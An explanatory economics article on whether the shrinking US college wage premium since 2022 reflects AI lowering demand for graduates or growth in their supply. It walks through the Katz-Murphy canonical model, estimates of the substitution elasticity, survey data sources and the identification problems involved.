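# Can Wage Data Tell AI-Driven Falls in Demand for Skilled Workers from Changes in the Supply of Graduates?

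## Why does a smaller pay gap for graduates not show by itself that AI is replacing them?

College graduates in the United States earn more on average than workers without a degree, a gap economists call the college wage premium. The premium shrank in the 1970s, when the large generation born after the Second World War was finishing university, and economists usually attribute that fall to the surge of graduates. It rose steeply in the 1980s and 1990s. After 2022 it shrank again. In an abstract posted on the blog Marginal Revolution as *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), the economists José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín interpret the recent fall as a drop in employers' demand for graduates. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so AI is an obvious possible cause.

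A smaller pay gap could mean that there are more graduates or that employers want them less, since either change can lower the price of graduate labour.

### What the premium measures

Economists usually express the premium as a difference between natural logarithms of pay, because equal steps on a log scale stand for equal proportional changes. The three economists put it at 0.626 for 2022. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power 0.626 gives 1.87, so graduates earned about 87 percent more per hour than other workers. A log point is 0.01 on this scale and is close to 1 percent for small changes, but a gap of 62.6 log points is 87 percent. By 2026 the premium had fallen to 0.575. This fall can be reported as 5.1 log points, as a drop of about 5 percent in graduates' relative pay, or as a decline in the premium from about 87 to about 78 percent. *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From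 A College Degree* (The College Investor, 2026) used the last form.

The size of the pay gap also depends on which workers one compares. The 87 percent figure compares everyone aged 16 to 64 who has at least a bachelor's degree with everyone who doesn't. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* makes the same split but uses the weekly pay of full-time, full-year workers, and finds a premium of about 90 percent in recent years. *The college wage premium has stagnated in recent years*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank, adjusts for age, gender and other traits and reports a premium of 0.521 log points, or about 68 percent, for 2022. The College Board compares full-time workers who hold four-year degrees with high-school graduates and gets about 60 percent. These are all reasonable measures, but a reader who takes one year's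 figure from one source and a later year's from another can find a fall that never happened.

### One price, two causes

The standard chart puts graduates' relative pay on the vertical axis and their relative supply on the horizontal axis. Relative supply is graduate labour divided by non-graduate labour, both measured in hours weighted by productivity. Economists base the weights on pay. In the Cleveland Fed's calculation, an experienced graduate who earns twice as much as a new one counts as twice as much labour. By this measure, relative supply rose from about 20 percent in the late 1960s to about 100 percent in recent years, so graduates now provide roughly half of all labour.

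Relative demand is a downward-sloping line on the same chart, because employers use more graduate labour when it becomes cheaper relative to non-graduate labour. The line moves when something other than pay changes what employers want. Economists usually explain its long movement in graduates' favour by skill-biased technical change, meaning new technology that raises demand for skilled workers relative to less skilled ones. *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, by the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz (2025), uses computers as the main example and attributes the rise in inequality after 1980 to strong demand for skilled workers from computerisation, together with slower growth in graduate supply.

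Suppose now that the premium falls by five log points. The supply of graduates may have grown along an unchanged demand line, or the line itself may have dropped while supply stood still. Richard Freeman, a Harvard labour economist, put the ambiguity into one equation in a report on the 1970s. In the notation of Freeman (1981), in *The Changing Economic Value of Higher Education in Developed Economies*, the change in graduates' relative pay is

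W = (x − s) / (ε + σ)

where x is the shift in relative demand and s the shift in relative supply. The term σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily employers replace graduates with non-graduates when relative pay changes, and ε is how strongly the supply of graduates responds to pay. Only the difference between x and s reaches the pay packet. Demand that grows by 2 percent a year against supply that grows by 4 percent gives exactly the same change in pay as demand that shrinks by 2 percent a year against a fixed supply.

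The graduate pay premium can fall while demand for graduates is rising, if supply grows faster. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz estimated that from 1915 to 1940, when the premium narrowed, relative demand for graduates grew by between 2.16 and 2.41 percent a year while supply grew by 3.19 percent, according to the NBER's summary of their work, *The Rise and Fall of the College Graduate Wage Premium*.

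If graduates' relative numbers and relative pay both fell, demand for them must have dropped. But their relative numbers nearly always rise. Graduates made up 31 percent of the American labour force in 2000 and 45 percent in January 2025, according to McKay's article for the Minneapolis Fed, *What happened to the college wage premium?* (2025). When their relative pay falls while their numbers rise, the larger supply could explain all of the fall in pay or only part of it. To find out, one has to estimate how far the extra graduates alone would have lowered the premium.

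The Cleveland Fed illustrates this with three points. Point A shows the graduate pay premium and the relative supply of graduates in the old market, and point B shows them today. Point B′ shows the premium that today's supply would produce on the old demand line. The vertical distance between B′ and B is the relative demand shift, the change in employers' demand for graduate relative to non-graduate labour. Demand rose if B lies above B′, even if the premium is lower at B than at A, and it fell only if B lies below B′. Nobody observes B′, because no survey records how many graduates employers would hire at every possible rate of pay. Its position depends on the slope of the demand line, which depends on sigma. The demand shift is therefore a residual, and it can include the effects of anything else that moves measured relative pay, such as a higher minimum wage or a change in the survey.

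### The fall of the 1970s

The graduate pay gap narrowed sharply in the 1970s. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, calculated that between 1971 and 1979 the real weekly pay of full-time workers with at least sixteen years of schooling fell by 10.1 log points, while that of workers with exactly twelve years rose by 1.4. The gap changed most among young workers. Among those with one to five years of experience, college graduates earned 1.61 times as much as high-school graduates in 1969 and 1.44 times as much in 1979.

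Freeman explained the fall in the graduate pay premium as a movement along a fairly stable demand curve. Between 1960 and 1970 the number of people entering university doubled or tripled in many developed countries, and those entrants reached the job market in the following decade. It is plausible to treat this as an education supply shock, meaning a change in the number or mix of graduates that does not come from employers' demand, because students enrolling in the 1960s could not have been responding to the pay of the 1970s. The fall in the premium across the developed world also fits an explanation based on university growth.

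The other symptoms were less informative. In Freeman's figures, unemployment among American college graduates rose from 0.9 percent in 1967 to 2.9 percent in 1975, and the share of people with some college education who worked in professional and technical jobs fell. A glut of graduates would produce both changes, but so would a fall in employers' demand for them. Freeman also considered whether unions and governments had propped up the pay of less educated workers during a slow decade, which would narrow the gap even if the number of graduates had not grown. Smith and Welch (1978), in *The overeducated American?*, reviewed Freeman's book on the subject and argued that it exaggerated the oversupply. They saw crowding among new entrants to the job market, which comes more from a large generation than from too many degrees.

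Later data strengthened the supply explanation. By 1987 the pay ratio for young workers had climbed to 1.82, so Katz and Murphy could look for an explanation that fitted both the fall and the recovery. Steady growth in demand for graduates, combined with uneven growth in their supply, largely fitted both. Demand alone could explain the pattern only if employers' demand for graduates had weakened for a decade and then recovered. This is a good argument, but it depends on data from the 1980s, so nobody could have made it in 1975.

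### Where the pay data come from

Most of the American evidence on the premium comes from one household survey, the Current Population Survey (CPS). The Census Bureau conducts it every month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), as BLS's *Current Population Survey* explains. The sample is about 60,000 eligible households, according to BLS's *Usual Weekly Earnings Technical Note*, but interviewers ask only a quarter of them about earnings.

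That quarter consists of the "outgoing rotation groups". A household takes part for four months, drops out for eight and then returns for four more, and workers report their current pay in the last month of each four-month period. According to BLS (1982), the regular monthly questions began in January 1979, and the agency limited them to a quarter of workers to reduce the burden on respondents.

For earlier years economists rely on the annual income supplement to the CPS, conducted around March, which covers earnings in the previous calendar year. Its pay data go back to 1963, and Katz and Murphy used it for their study. The monthly questions yield almost three times as many observations, according to IPUMS's *Outgoing Rotation Group/Earner Study User Notes*, and they match a person's current job to current pay instead of last year's. They are therefore better for detecting a recent change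 in pay trends.

Employer surveys are much larger. In 2003 the monthly payroll survey, the Current Employment Statistics, covered about 160,000 businesses and government agencies and roughly a third of all nonfarm payroll workers, according to BLS. The Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics give pay by occupation and industry, so *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) uses them to compare jobs. Neither survey records whether a worker has a degree, so researchers cannot calculate a college wage premium directly from either.

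The household data also measure top earnings inconsistently over time. To protect privacy, the Census Bureau does not publish the exact earnings of the best-paid respondents. In April 2023 it switched from replacing them with a fixed cap to replacing them with an average that it recomputes each month. *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a paper on AI and the returns to schooling, notes that the recorded pay of these workers jumped as a result. Since many of them are graduates, the change can inflate the measured premium, so a series that ignores it would probably understate a fall after 2022.

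### Why forecasters of AI watch a pay statistic

Some AI forecasters are looking for early signs of transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. It could do so, for example, through labour substitution, where employers use AI to replace workers rather than to make them more productive. If employers replaced graduates with AI on a large scale, they would want fewer graduates at any given rate of pay, and the demand line would drop.

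In the slides for *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, Katz distinguishes machine learning from older computing. A conventional program needs explicit instructions, so it suits routine clerical and production tasks. A machine-learning system infers what to do from examples, so it can take on work that no one has written down as rules, such as analysing data or drafting a presentation. Graduates do much of that work. Computing favoured them for decades, but machine learning could in principle reduce demand for them. It could just as well raise demand by making each graduate more productive.

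Pay data are also practical as a warning signal because they are public, the monthly series is more than four decades old, and they are hard to manipulate. A developer can train a model to do well on a known test, but has no comparable way to influence the wages that thousands of households report to Census interviewers.

A smaller pay gap can show that AI is replacing graduates only if the analysis passes two tests. It must distinguish a fall in demand for graduates from a rise in their supply, which requires good counts of graduates and a defensible estimate of the demand curve's slope. It must then distinguish the effect of AI from everything else that could have lowered demand. Passing the first test, even perfectly, does not help with the second. Katz's slides illustrate this with a chart comparing the actual graduate pay premium with the prediction of a long-run model of supply and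 demand. The two lines diverge after the pandemic, and beside the gap between them Katz lists remote work, AI, tight labour markets and inflation, each with a question mark.

Timing does not show that AI is replacing graduates either, because demand for them had weakened before ChatGPT existed. McKay describes research by Leila Bengali, Robert Valletta and Cindy Zhao at the San Francisco Fed, who found that in 2010 there were 1.2 online job advertisements requiring a degree for every one that did not. By 2020 there were 0.6. Bengali told McKay about the premium's long stagnation: "I would not interpret this as being attributable specifically to AI." Anyone who attributes a fall after 2022 to AI has to show that it is more than a continuation of the older trend.

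## How does the decomposition turn pay and graduate numbers into a demand shift?

Most economists use the canonical model to place point B′, the premium that today's graduate numbers would have produced on the old demand line. The model treats the whole economy as a single firm hiring two kinds of labour, and it needs only two data series, relative pay and relative hours of work. The idea goes back to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who in the 1970s described the pay gap as the outcome of a race between technology, which raises the demand for skill, and education, which supplies it. Katz and Murphy fitted the model to American data in 1992, and Goldin and Katz based their 2008 book *The Race between Education and Technology* on it. In their 2012 review of that book, *What Does Human Capital Do?*, Acemoglu and Autor credit the model with explaining most of the movement in the premium over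 the nine decades to 2005.

### From an output equation to a pay gap

In the notation of Katz's 2025 talk, with the time subscripts left out, the economy's output Y is

Y = [α(aS)^ρ + (1 − α)(bU)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

S is the quantity of graduate labour and U the quantity of all other labour. An hour of each has productivity a and b respectively, so better tools for graduates raise a. The share of the economy's work that falls to graduates is α. The exponent ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Employers need the two kinds of labour in fixed proportions when σ is zero, and the two become interchangeable as σ grows without limit. Economists call this a production function with constant elasticity of substitution because σ is the same whatever mix of workers the economy employs.

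The next step assumes competition. An employer goes on hiring graduates until the last hour of graduate work adds just as much to output as it costs, so each group's wage equals its marginal product. Differentiating Y with respect to S and then U gives

graduate wage = α × a^ρ × S^(ρ − 1) × Y^(1 − ρ)

other wage = (1 − α) × b^ρ × U^(ρ − 1) × Y^(1 − ρ)

Dividing the first line by the second removes Y, which is why the method needs no data on output. Taking logarithms and replacing ρ with σ then gives the log premium:

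log premium = ln[α/(1 − α)] + ((σ − 1)/σ) × ln(a/b) − (1/σ) × ln(S/U)

Only the last term contains graduate numbers. The other two describe technology, and economists usually fold them into a single demand index, D = σ × ln[α/(1 − α)] + (σ − 1) × ln(a/b). The equation then shortens to

log premium = (1/σ) × [D − ln(S/U)]

If relative supply rises by 1 percent and D stays put, the premium falls by 1/σ percent. Solving for D and looking at changes between two dates gives the formula that does the work:

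change in D = σ × change in log premium + change in ln(S/U)

D is measured in units of labour. A change of −5 log points means that, at the old relative pay, employers would want about 5 percent less graduate labour relative to other labour. Freeman's formula from the 1970s also had a term for how graduate numbers respond to pay. This model omits that term and takes the hours people actually worked as given, whatever determined them. Katz and Murphy require only that the observed pay and hours lie on the demand curve.

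### The same fall from two causes

In an invented economy, graduates earn $40 an hour and everyone else earns $25, so the wage ratio is 1.6 and the log premium is 0.470. Some years later, graduates earn $38.05 and the others still earn $25, so the premium has fallen by 5 log points to 0.420. With σ set to 1.6, the table shows the demand shift for three possible changes in graduate numbers, all in log points.

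| | Graduate boom | Hiring slump | Both rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in premium | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| σ × change in premium | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Change in relative supply | +8 | 0 | +12 |
| Change in demand | 0 | −8 | +4 |

In the graduate boom, 8 log points of extra supply lower the premium by 8/1.6 = 5 log points, which accounts for the whole fall. In the hiring slump, the number of graduates has not changed, so the whole fall comes from demand. When supply and demand both rise, the extra graduates alone would have lowered the premium by 7.5 log points, but stronger demand raised it by 2.5.

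### Counting graduate labour

Katz and Murphy built their pay and quantity series from 25 years of the March survey, which covered about 1.4 million workers. They sorted people into 320 groups by sex, four levels of schooling and forty single years of experience, and used different samples to measure pay and quantity. For pay, they wanted a sample whose make-up stayed much the same from year to year, so they kept full-time employees who had been in the labour force for at least 39 weeks and dropped the self-employed and anyone on very low pay. For quantity, they wanted to include all labour, so they counted the hours of everyone who had worked at least a week.

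Katz and Murphy weighted each group's hours by its average relative pay from 1963 to 1987, which they used as a measure of productivity. If the weights followed current pay instead of staying fixed, a cut in graduates' pay would look like a cut in their numbers.

The model includes only two kinds of worker, high-school graduates and college graduates, and many people are neither. Katz and Murphy measured how closely the pay of people with some college tracked the pay of each group, and used the result to count one such worker as 0.69 of a high-school graduate plus 0.29 of a college graduate. They counted a high-school dropout as 0.93 of a high-school graduate and −0.05 of a college graduate. Others use simpler rules. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, assign half of the workers with some college to each group. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation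 in the College Wage Premium*, weight the hours of dropouts, people with some college and people with higher degrees by their relative earnings, and report that their main findings hold under other treatments.

The premium also needs adjusting, because average graduate pay drops when the average graduate gets younger, even if no employer cuts anyone's pay. Katz and Murphy therefore calculated the pay ratio separately for sixteen groups defined by sex and experience, then averaged the ratios with fixed weights. Acemoglu and Autor (2011), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, make a similar adjustment by regressing log weekly pay on schooling, experience and race, separately for men and women in each year. Bengali and colleagues estimate a premium for each of sixteen groups defined by age and sex. The adjustment is often small. For 2023, they find a raw gap of about 75 percent between college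 and high-school graduates and an adjusted gap of 71 percent.

The quantity series, S, measures hours worked, so a graduate who loses a job and stops working drops out of it. If AI led employers to cut graduate hours by 5 percent and leave pay unchanged, the formula would still give a 5 percent fall in demand, all of it through the supply term.

In Katz and Murphy's tables, the pay of college graduates fell by 11.5 log points relative to that of high-school graduates between 1971 and 1979, while their relative labour grew by 28.9 log points. With σ at 1.41, the value they estimated, the change in relative demand is roughly 1.41 × (−11.5) + 28.9, or about +13 log points. Relative demand for graduates therefore rose even though their pay premium fell. The same calculation for 1963 to 1987 gives demand growth of about 3 percent a year, compared with Katz and Murphy's own figure of about 4.5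 percent. The estimates differ largely because this rough calculation leaves out dropouts, whose share of all hours worked shrank from 39.2 to 12.6 percent, so the result depends heavily on which workers are included in U.

### How Katz and Murphy estimated sigma

Before choosing a value for σ, Katz and Murphy tested whether demand had changed. They merged workers into 64 groups and compared five-year averages of each group's relative pay and share of the work. If demand had not changed, the groups whose share grew should, taken together, have seen their relative pay fall. Five of the six comparisons among the averages centred on 1965, 1970, 1975 and 1980 fit this pattern, and the sixth was too close to call. In every comparison with the average centred on 1985, the groups that had grown had, taken together, also gained in relative pay. A growing supply of graduates could therefore explain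 the pay changes of the 1970s, but changes in supply alone could not explain those of the 1980s.

To put a number on σ they needed to know how demand had moved, and nobody had measured that. They assumed that D had grown in a straight line and regressed the log premium on relative supply and the calendar year:

log premium = constant − 0.709 × ln(S/U) + 0.033 × year

The coefficient on supply is −1/σ, so σ is 1/0.709, or about 1.41. The coefficient on the year implies that the premium would have risen by 3.3 log points a year if relative supply had not grown. Multiplying this growth in relative pay by σ gives growth in D of about 4.7 percent a year. That is close to the 4.5 percent that Katz and Murphy infer more directly. Relative supply grew at that rate and the premium had almost no trend, so relative demand must have grown about as fast.

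The estimate of σ comes from uneven growth in the supply of graduates. Graduate labour grew more slowly than its trend until 1971, faster until about 1979 and more slowly again in the 1980s, and the premium tended to move in the opposite direction. The regression explains about half of the variation in the premium and fits worst in the late 1970s and early 1980s. If demand for graduates weakened in the same years as the university boom reached the job market, the regression would overstate how much of the fall in the premium was due to the boom.

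Katz and Murphy were sceptical of an elasticity estimated from 25 yearly observations that were not independent, so they also picked values of σ and computed the D that each one implied. With σ between 0.5 and 1, demand grew fairly steadily. With higher values, demand growth slowed in the 1970s and sped up greatly in the 1980s. Acemoglu and Autor, in their 2012 review, follow the original method as closely as they could and estimate σ at 1.6 for the same years, which is the value used in the examples here. The right value is still in dispute, as is the practice of choosing among specifications, which Francis (2026) criticises in *Specification Searching in the Race between Education and Technology*.

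D has to be checked against evidence from outside the model. Katz and Murphy did this using the mix of industries and occupations. If employment moves towards hospitals and law firms and away from steel mills, demand for graduates should rise by a predictable amount. Their index of this effect rose by 10.2 percent in 1971–79 and by 9.9 percent in 1979–87, about a third of the growth in demand that the model required. Foreign trade also raised demand for graduates in the 1980s, but its effect was small next to the growth in graduate numbers. The rest of the shift happened within narrow industries and occupations, and Katz and Murphy thought skill-biased technical change was the likely reason. They had ruled out some other explanations but had not measured the technology.

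A fall in demand can mean either a negative change in D or growth in D below its old trend. If D stays constant for a year, the formula gives a demand shift of zero, but growth is 4.5 percentage points below a trend of 4.5 percent a year. Predictions from the canonical model, such as the one in Katz's chart of the years since the pandemic, include the trend, so a gap can open between the chart's two lines while demand for graduates is still growing.

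### Where AI would enter the formula

If software takes over work that graduates used to do, their share of tasks, α, falls. The canonical model allows for this, but it treats α as a single number, so it can't show which tasks moved or why. Acemoglu and Autor think changing the share directly is workable but lacks clear microfoundations. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) argues more broadly that production-function models cannot capture shifts in tasks at all.

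Acemoglu and Restrepo model output as the product of a large set of tasks, each done by skilled workers, unskilled workers or machines. When machines take over some of one group's tasks, that group's relative pay falls by the share of its tasks that it lost, divided by σ. They derive this for less skilled workers, but add that AI may lower the premium by replacing skilled workers' tasks. If graduates lose 5 percent of their tasks and σ is 1.6, the premium falls by 5/1.6, or about 3 log points, and multiplying by σ again gives a change in D of −5. D falls whether σ is above or below 1. New tasks that suit graduates raise D in the same way, so if AI removes 5 percent of graduates' tasks and creates as many new ones, the formula gives no change in D.

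Automation can shift demand with very little growth in productivity, which makes it hard to rule out as a cause. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that if better technology for graduates alone had caused the rise in the premium between 1963 and 1987, a would have had to grow by 11.3 percent a year, and the productivity of the whole economy by at least 1.9 percent. Productivity grew by 1.2 percent. If machines took over less skilled workers' tasks and did them 30 percent more cheaply, growth of 0.54 percent would be enough to explain the rise. By the same logic, the absence of a productivity boom does not rule out a fall in demand for graduates caused by AI.

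Their evidence from 44 American industries fits the mechanism, though so far it has worked in graduates' favour. Between 1987 and 2016, relative demand for college workers rose by about 8 percent more in industries where automation displaced 10 percent more labour. They measured automation as the part of a fall in labour's share of income that changes in wages and other input prices could not explain, so this measure is also a residual. Even if it is right, automation accounts for at most 0.44 percentage points of the 2.4 percent annual growth in demand for graduates.

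**Higher productivity.** AI could also make people faster at their existing tasks without changing the division of tasks. This changes a/b, and D changes by (σ − 1) × the change in ln(a/b). Suppose AI makes graduates 10 log points more productive and leaves everyone else's productivity unchanged. If σ is 1.6, D rises by 6 log points and the premium by 3.75. If σ is 1, neither changes. If σ is 0.8, D falls by 2 and the premium by 2.5.

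Workers can lose relative pay by becoming more productive. Suppose an operation needs a surgeon and a nurse for the same length of time. If surgeons learn to work twice as fast and nurses do not, the hospital has more surgeons than it can use, and surgeons' relative pay falls. When σ is above 1, employers shift enough work to the group that has become more productive that its relative pay rises. Acemoglu and Autor put most estimates of σ between college and other workers at 1.4 to 2, so tools that mainly help graduates would ordinarily be expected to raise the premium.

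AI may not mainly help graduates, though. Katz's slides list studies of professional writing, customer support, software development and driving in which generative AI raised productivity most among novices and less skilled workers. If non-graduates' productivity rose about 8 log points more than graduates' across the economy, then with σ at 1.6, D would fall by 5 log points and the premium by 3, even though AI had not taken over anyone's work. That assumption is very uncertain, because the studies compare better and worse workers in the same job, and in writing and software most of the weaker workers have degrees themselves.

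Household surveys do not record the work of an AI system that drafts contracts in place of a graduate. Suppose that such systems do work equal to 5 percent of all graduate labour, and that employers treat it as a perfect substitute. The true supply of graduate-type labour is then 1.05 × S, a rise of 4.9 log points, and the premium falls by 4.9/1.6, or about 3. Measured S is unchanged, so the formula gives a demand shift of 1.6 × (−3.05) + 0, or about −5, even though demand for graduate-type work has not fallen. The fall in the premium comes from extra supply that the data leave out. Katz and Murphy noted that when there are other inputs in production, D must include the effects of changes in the prices or supplies of those inputs.

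Real AI is unlikely to be a perfect substitute for high-skill workers. In *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium*, Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2023) use a production function in which robots can replace low-skill workers and AI can replace high-skill workers, each to some degree. They prove that more AI lowers the skill premium if and only if AI replaces high-skill workers more easily than low-skill workers do. If both substitute equally well, AI does not change the premium. If AI is the poorer substitute, it raises the premium because it helps high-skill workers more than it competes with them.

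In Bloom and colleagues' numerical example, the elasticity is 1.5 between the two kinds of work and 2 between AI and high-skill workers. Without AI, high-skill workers earn 2.00 times as much as the others. With a stock of AI worth half the stock of industrial robots, the ratio falls to 1.70, and with twice the stock of robots it falls to 1.52. The decomposition turns the first of these falls into a drop in demand of about 25 log points, although the production function has not changed. The direction of this result is more informative than its size, because the size depends heavily on the weight the example gives to AI. The robots in the example are worth $17.3 billion, so less than $9 billion of AI takes 30 percentage points off the premium. Bloom and colleagues also warn that robots, other capital and the number of graduates would all change at the same time, and more robots would offset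 some of the fall.

The formula gives −5 whether graduates lose 5 percent of their tasks, other workers gain 8 log points in relative productivity, or uncounted AI does 5 percent of graduates' work. Graduates' real pay can help distinguish these cases. In the canonical model, better tools for either group raise the real pay of both, so if non-graduates are catching up, graduates should also earn more than before. If AI takes graduates' tasks or adds to the supply of graduate work, their real pay can fall. A fall would not by itself show that AI is the cause, since a surge of human graduates has the same effect in the model, but the surveys count those graduates.

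## How much does the answer depend on assumptions that cannot be checked?

The canonical model gives economists one equation for each year, with two unknowns, σ and that year's demand index D. Each extra year of data adds an equation but also a new unknown D, so waiting for more data does not help.

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the Elasticity of Factor Substitution and Bias of Technical Change*, proved that the prices and quantities observed in one economy are not enough to determine both the elasticity of substitution between two inputs and how far technical change favours one over the other. Without some assumption about the path of technology, they write, "the same time series could have been generated by an alternative production function". Stewart and Li, in *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*, quote the passage in a study of capital and labour.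 Bowlus, Lochner and colleagues (2021), in *Wages, Skills, and Skill-Biased Technical Change*, make the same point about graduates and other workers.

### Two economies with the same data

In this invented example, the first two rows show what a survey would record, and the last two show the values of D that the formula gives for two choices of σ.

| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
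| Log premium | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Log relative supply | −0.60 | −0.30 | −0.18 |
| D if σ is 1.6 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| D if σ is 4 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 1.62 |

Both versions reproduce the premium exactly. In year 20, for instance, (0.54 + 0.18)/1.6 and (1.62 + 0.18)/4 both equal 0.45. But over the second decade, demand for graduates rose by 4 log points if σ is 1.6 and fell by 8 if σ is 4. The sign changes at σ = 2.4, which is the growth in supply (12 log points) divided by the fall in the premium (5 log points).

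If there were a clear shock to the supply of graduates, researchers could estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers, from the response of pay, and then work out D, the relative demand for graduates. Such shocks are rare, so most studies instead make assumptions about how D changes over time.

### What each restriction costs

Katz and Murphy assumed that D follows a straight line, which replaces 25 unknown yearly values with a starting level and a slope. Bowlus and colleagues re-estimated σ for other periods and with other assumptions about D, and the table shows the results. Some rows use the standard pay and supply series, and others use series that adjust for changes in workers' skill.

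| Assumed path of demand | Years | Series | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1963–1987 | Standard | 1.6 |
| Straight line | 1988–2008 | Standard | −3.5 |
| Straight line | 1963–2008 | Standard | 3.0 |
| Straight line | 1963–2017 | Standard | 4.7 |
| Line with a break in 1992 | 1963–2008 | Standard | 1.5 |
| Cubic curve | 1963–2017 | Standard | 2.2 |
| Cubic curve | 1963–2017 | Skill-adjusted | 2.8 |
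| Jumps at recessions | 1963–2017 | Skill-adjusted | 3.9–5.2 |
| Tied to IT investment | 1963–2017 | Skill-adjusted | 5.0–6.5 |

A σ of −3.5 would mean that extra graduates raise graduates' relative pay, which the model rules out. The standard measure of relative supply grew by 4.4 percent a year until 1982 and by 1.9 percent a year from then to 2008. Bowlus and colleagues find that the estimate of σ has the wrong sign unless the data include enough years before and after that slowdown. The classic estimate therefore depends largely on that one slowdown.

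In the straight-line model for 1963–1987, the premium grows by 2.7 log points a year, less 0.626 log points for each log point of growth in relative supply. If relative supply grows by 8 log points over four years, the model predicts that the premium will rise by about 6 log points. If the premium instead falls by 5, the shortfall is 11 log points of pay, or about 17 log points of demand. But the formula for D gives a change of 1.6 × (−5) + 8 = 0, so demand hasn't fallen. The whole shortfall comes from the assumption that demand would keep growing at its old pace.

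The assumption that relative demand for graduates grows along a straight line failed long before ChatGPT. Bengali and colleagues fit a model with this trend to data from 1961–1996 and extend it forward. The model overstates the graduate wage premium by more and more after the late 1990s, and by about 25 log points in 2023. Almost any recent year therefore looks like a collapse in demand when compared with this trend.

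A more flexible demand trend fits the data better, but it can absorb the shift being studied. If the economist lets the trend break at the end of 2022, whatever happened next will show up as slower growth in demand, leaving no unexplained fall. A smooth curve fitted through 2026 has to start turning down before 2022 to get close to the last few points, so a sudden fall will look like a gradual slowdown that began earlier. At the extreme, a separate demand term for each year fits perfectly and leaves σ undetermined.

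The estimate of σ also depends heavily on the curve assumed for demand. From the same 1961–2023 data, Bengali and colleagues get a σ of about 7 with a straight line and about 2.4 with a quadratic curve. The break in 1992 keeps σ near its classic value, but it implies that growth in demand for graduates slowed while computers were spreading fast. Acemoglu and Autor themselves thought this went against common intuition about the period.

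Assuming that productivity changes smoothly does not always solve the identification problem either. Stewart and Li took a method that had given encouraging results for capital and labour in the United States and applied it to Canadian data for 1961–2012. The method estimates the production function together with the demand for each input, and lets each input's productivity growth speed up or slow down smoothly. They found several separate sets of parameters at which the fit peaked, and could not reliably tell substitution from the bias of technology.

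**Breaks at recessions.** Bowlus and colleagues let D jump at each recession, and in one version its slope can change too. They cite research suggesting that firms often adopt new technology during downturns. They then estimate σ only from movements between recessions. The version with both jumps and slope changes fits well, but it uses 17 parameters for 55 years of data. Its supply coefficient is −0.193 with a standard error of about 0.08, so a conventional 95 percent interval for σ runs from about 3 to about 30. If AI spread during a recession, a single jump would combine the effects of both.

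**A trend tied to investment.** The remaining approach in the table replaces the assumed curve with measured investment. Bowlus and colleagues let demand follow private investment in information-processing equipment and software as a share of GDP, plus a straight-line trend to allow for the falling price of computers. The model reproduces the rise in graduates' relative pay in the 1980s and 1990s, the fall after 2000 and the later recovery. It is the most attractive of these restrictions because it also uses information from outside the pay data.

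Economists still have to assume how spending translates into demand. Bowlus and colleagues say the exact relationship is unknown, so they try several. In the simplest, the premium is about 5 log points higher for each additional percentage point of GDP spent on this equipment and software. Applying that relationship to the AI boom would mean assuming that AI investment favours graduates, as earlier computing did. A fall in the premium would then look even more surprising than before, and the model could not show that the relationship had reversed.

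### The skill of graduates

The standard series also assume that a graduate of a given age and sex supplies as much skill today as one did in the 1960s. Bowlus and colleagues drop this assumption. They estimate the price of skill from changes in the median pay of men late in their careers, aged 50 to 59 for college graduates and 46 to 55 for high-school graduates. They argue that people at these ages have mostly stopped adding to their skills, so a change in their pay reflects a change in the price of those skills.

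By this method, the price of graduate skill relative to other skill started to fall in the mid-1990s, while the standard premium was still rising. The standard premium rose by about 23 log points between 1980 and 2000. Bowlus and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of that rise to an improvement in graduates' skills relative to other workers'. They attribute the rest to the net effect of technology, which added about 20 log points, and the growing supply of graduates, which subtracted 12.

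This accounting has to assume that graduates of different ages supply the same kind of skill in different amounts. If AI lowered demand mainly for junior graduates, the pay of men in their fifties might hardly move. The method would then show a fall in young graduates' skill and no fall in demand.

### Borrowing sigma from other studies

An economist can take σ from the literature instead of estimating it, then calculate D directly. This avoids choosing a trend, but the borrowed value usually comes from a regression that includes one. The usual value of σ is about 1.5, close to Katz and Murphy's estimate of 1.4 and the 1.6 of later replications.

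Havranek, Irsova and colleagues (2021), in *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought*, collected 729 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between skilled and unskilled labor from 76 studies. After they limited the influence of extreme values, the mean was 1.9 and the median 1.4. The estimates agree less than these averages suggest, since only 253 lie between 1 and 2 and 216 lie between 0 and 1.

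Two biases affect these estimates. Publication bias arises when researchers or journals hold back results that are statistically insignificant or have the wrong sign. Attenuation bias arises because noise in the measured supply of graduates pushes the supply coefficient, −1/σ, towards zero, so the estimate of σ is too high.

Havranek, Irsova and colleagues drew opposite conclusions at two stages of the same project. In their 2021 working paper, correcting for publication bias lowered the mean elasticity, σ, from 1.9 to about 1, and further corrections put σ for the United States between 0.6 and 0.9. The published article, *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2024), finds that publication bias exaggerates the inverse, 1/σ, and outweighs attenuation bias. It puts the corrected mean elasticity at 4, with a lower bound of 2.

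The two versions treat publication selection differently. The working paper tests for missing small or negative values of σ, while the article tests for missing small values of 1/σ, which correspond to large values of σ. For example, two studies with supply coefficients (−1/σ) of −0.1 and −0.7 have elasticities of 10 and 1.4. These average 5.7, but the average coefficient of −0.4 implies an elasticity of 2.5. If the first study went unpublished because its coefficient was close to zero, readers would see only the elasticity of 1.4.

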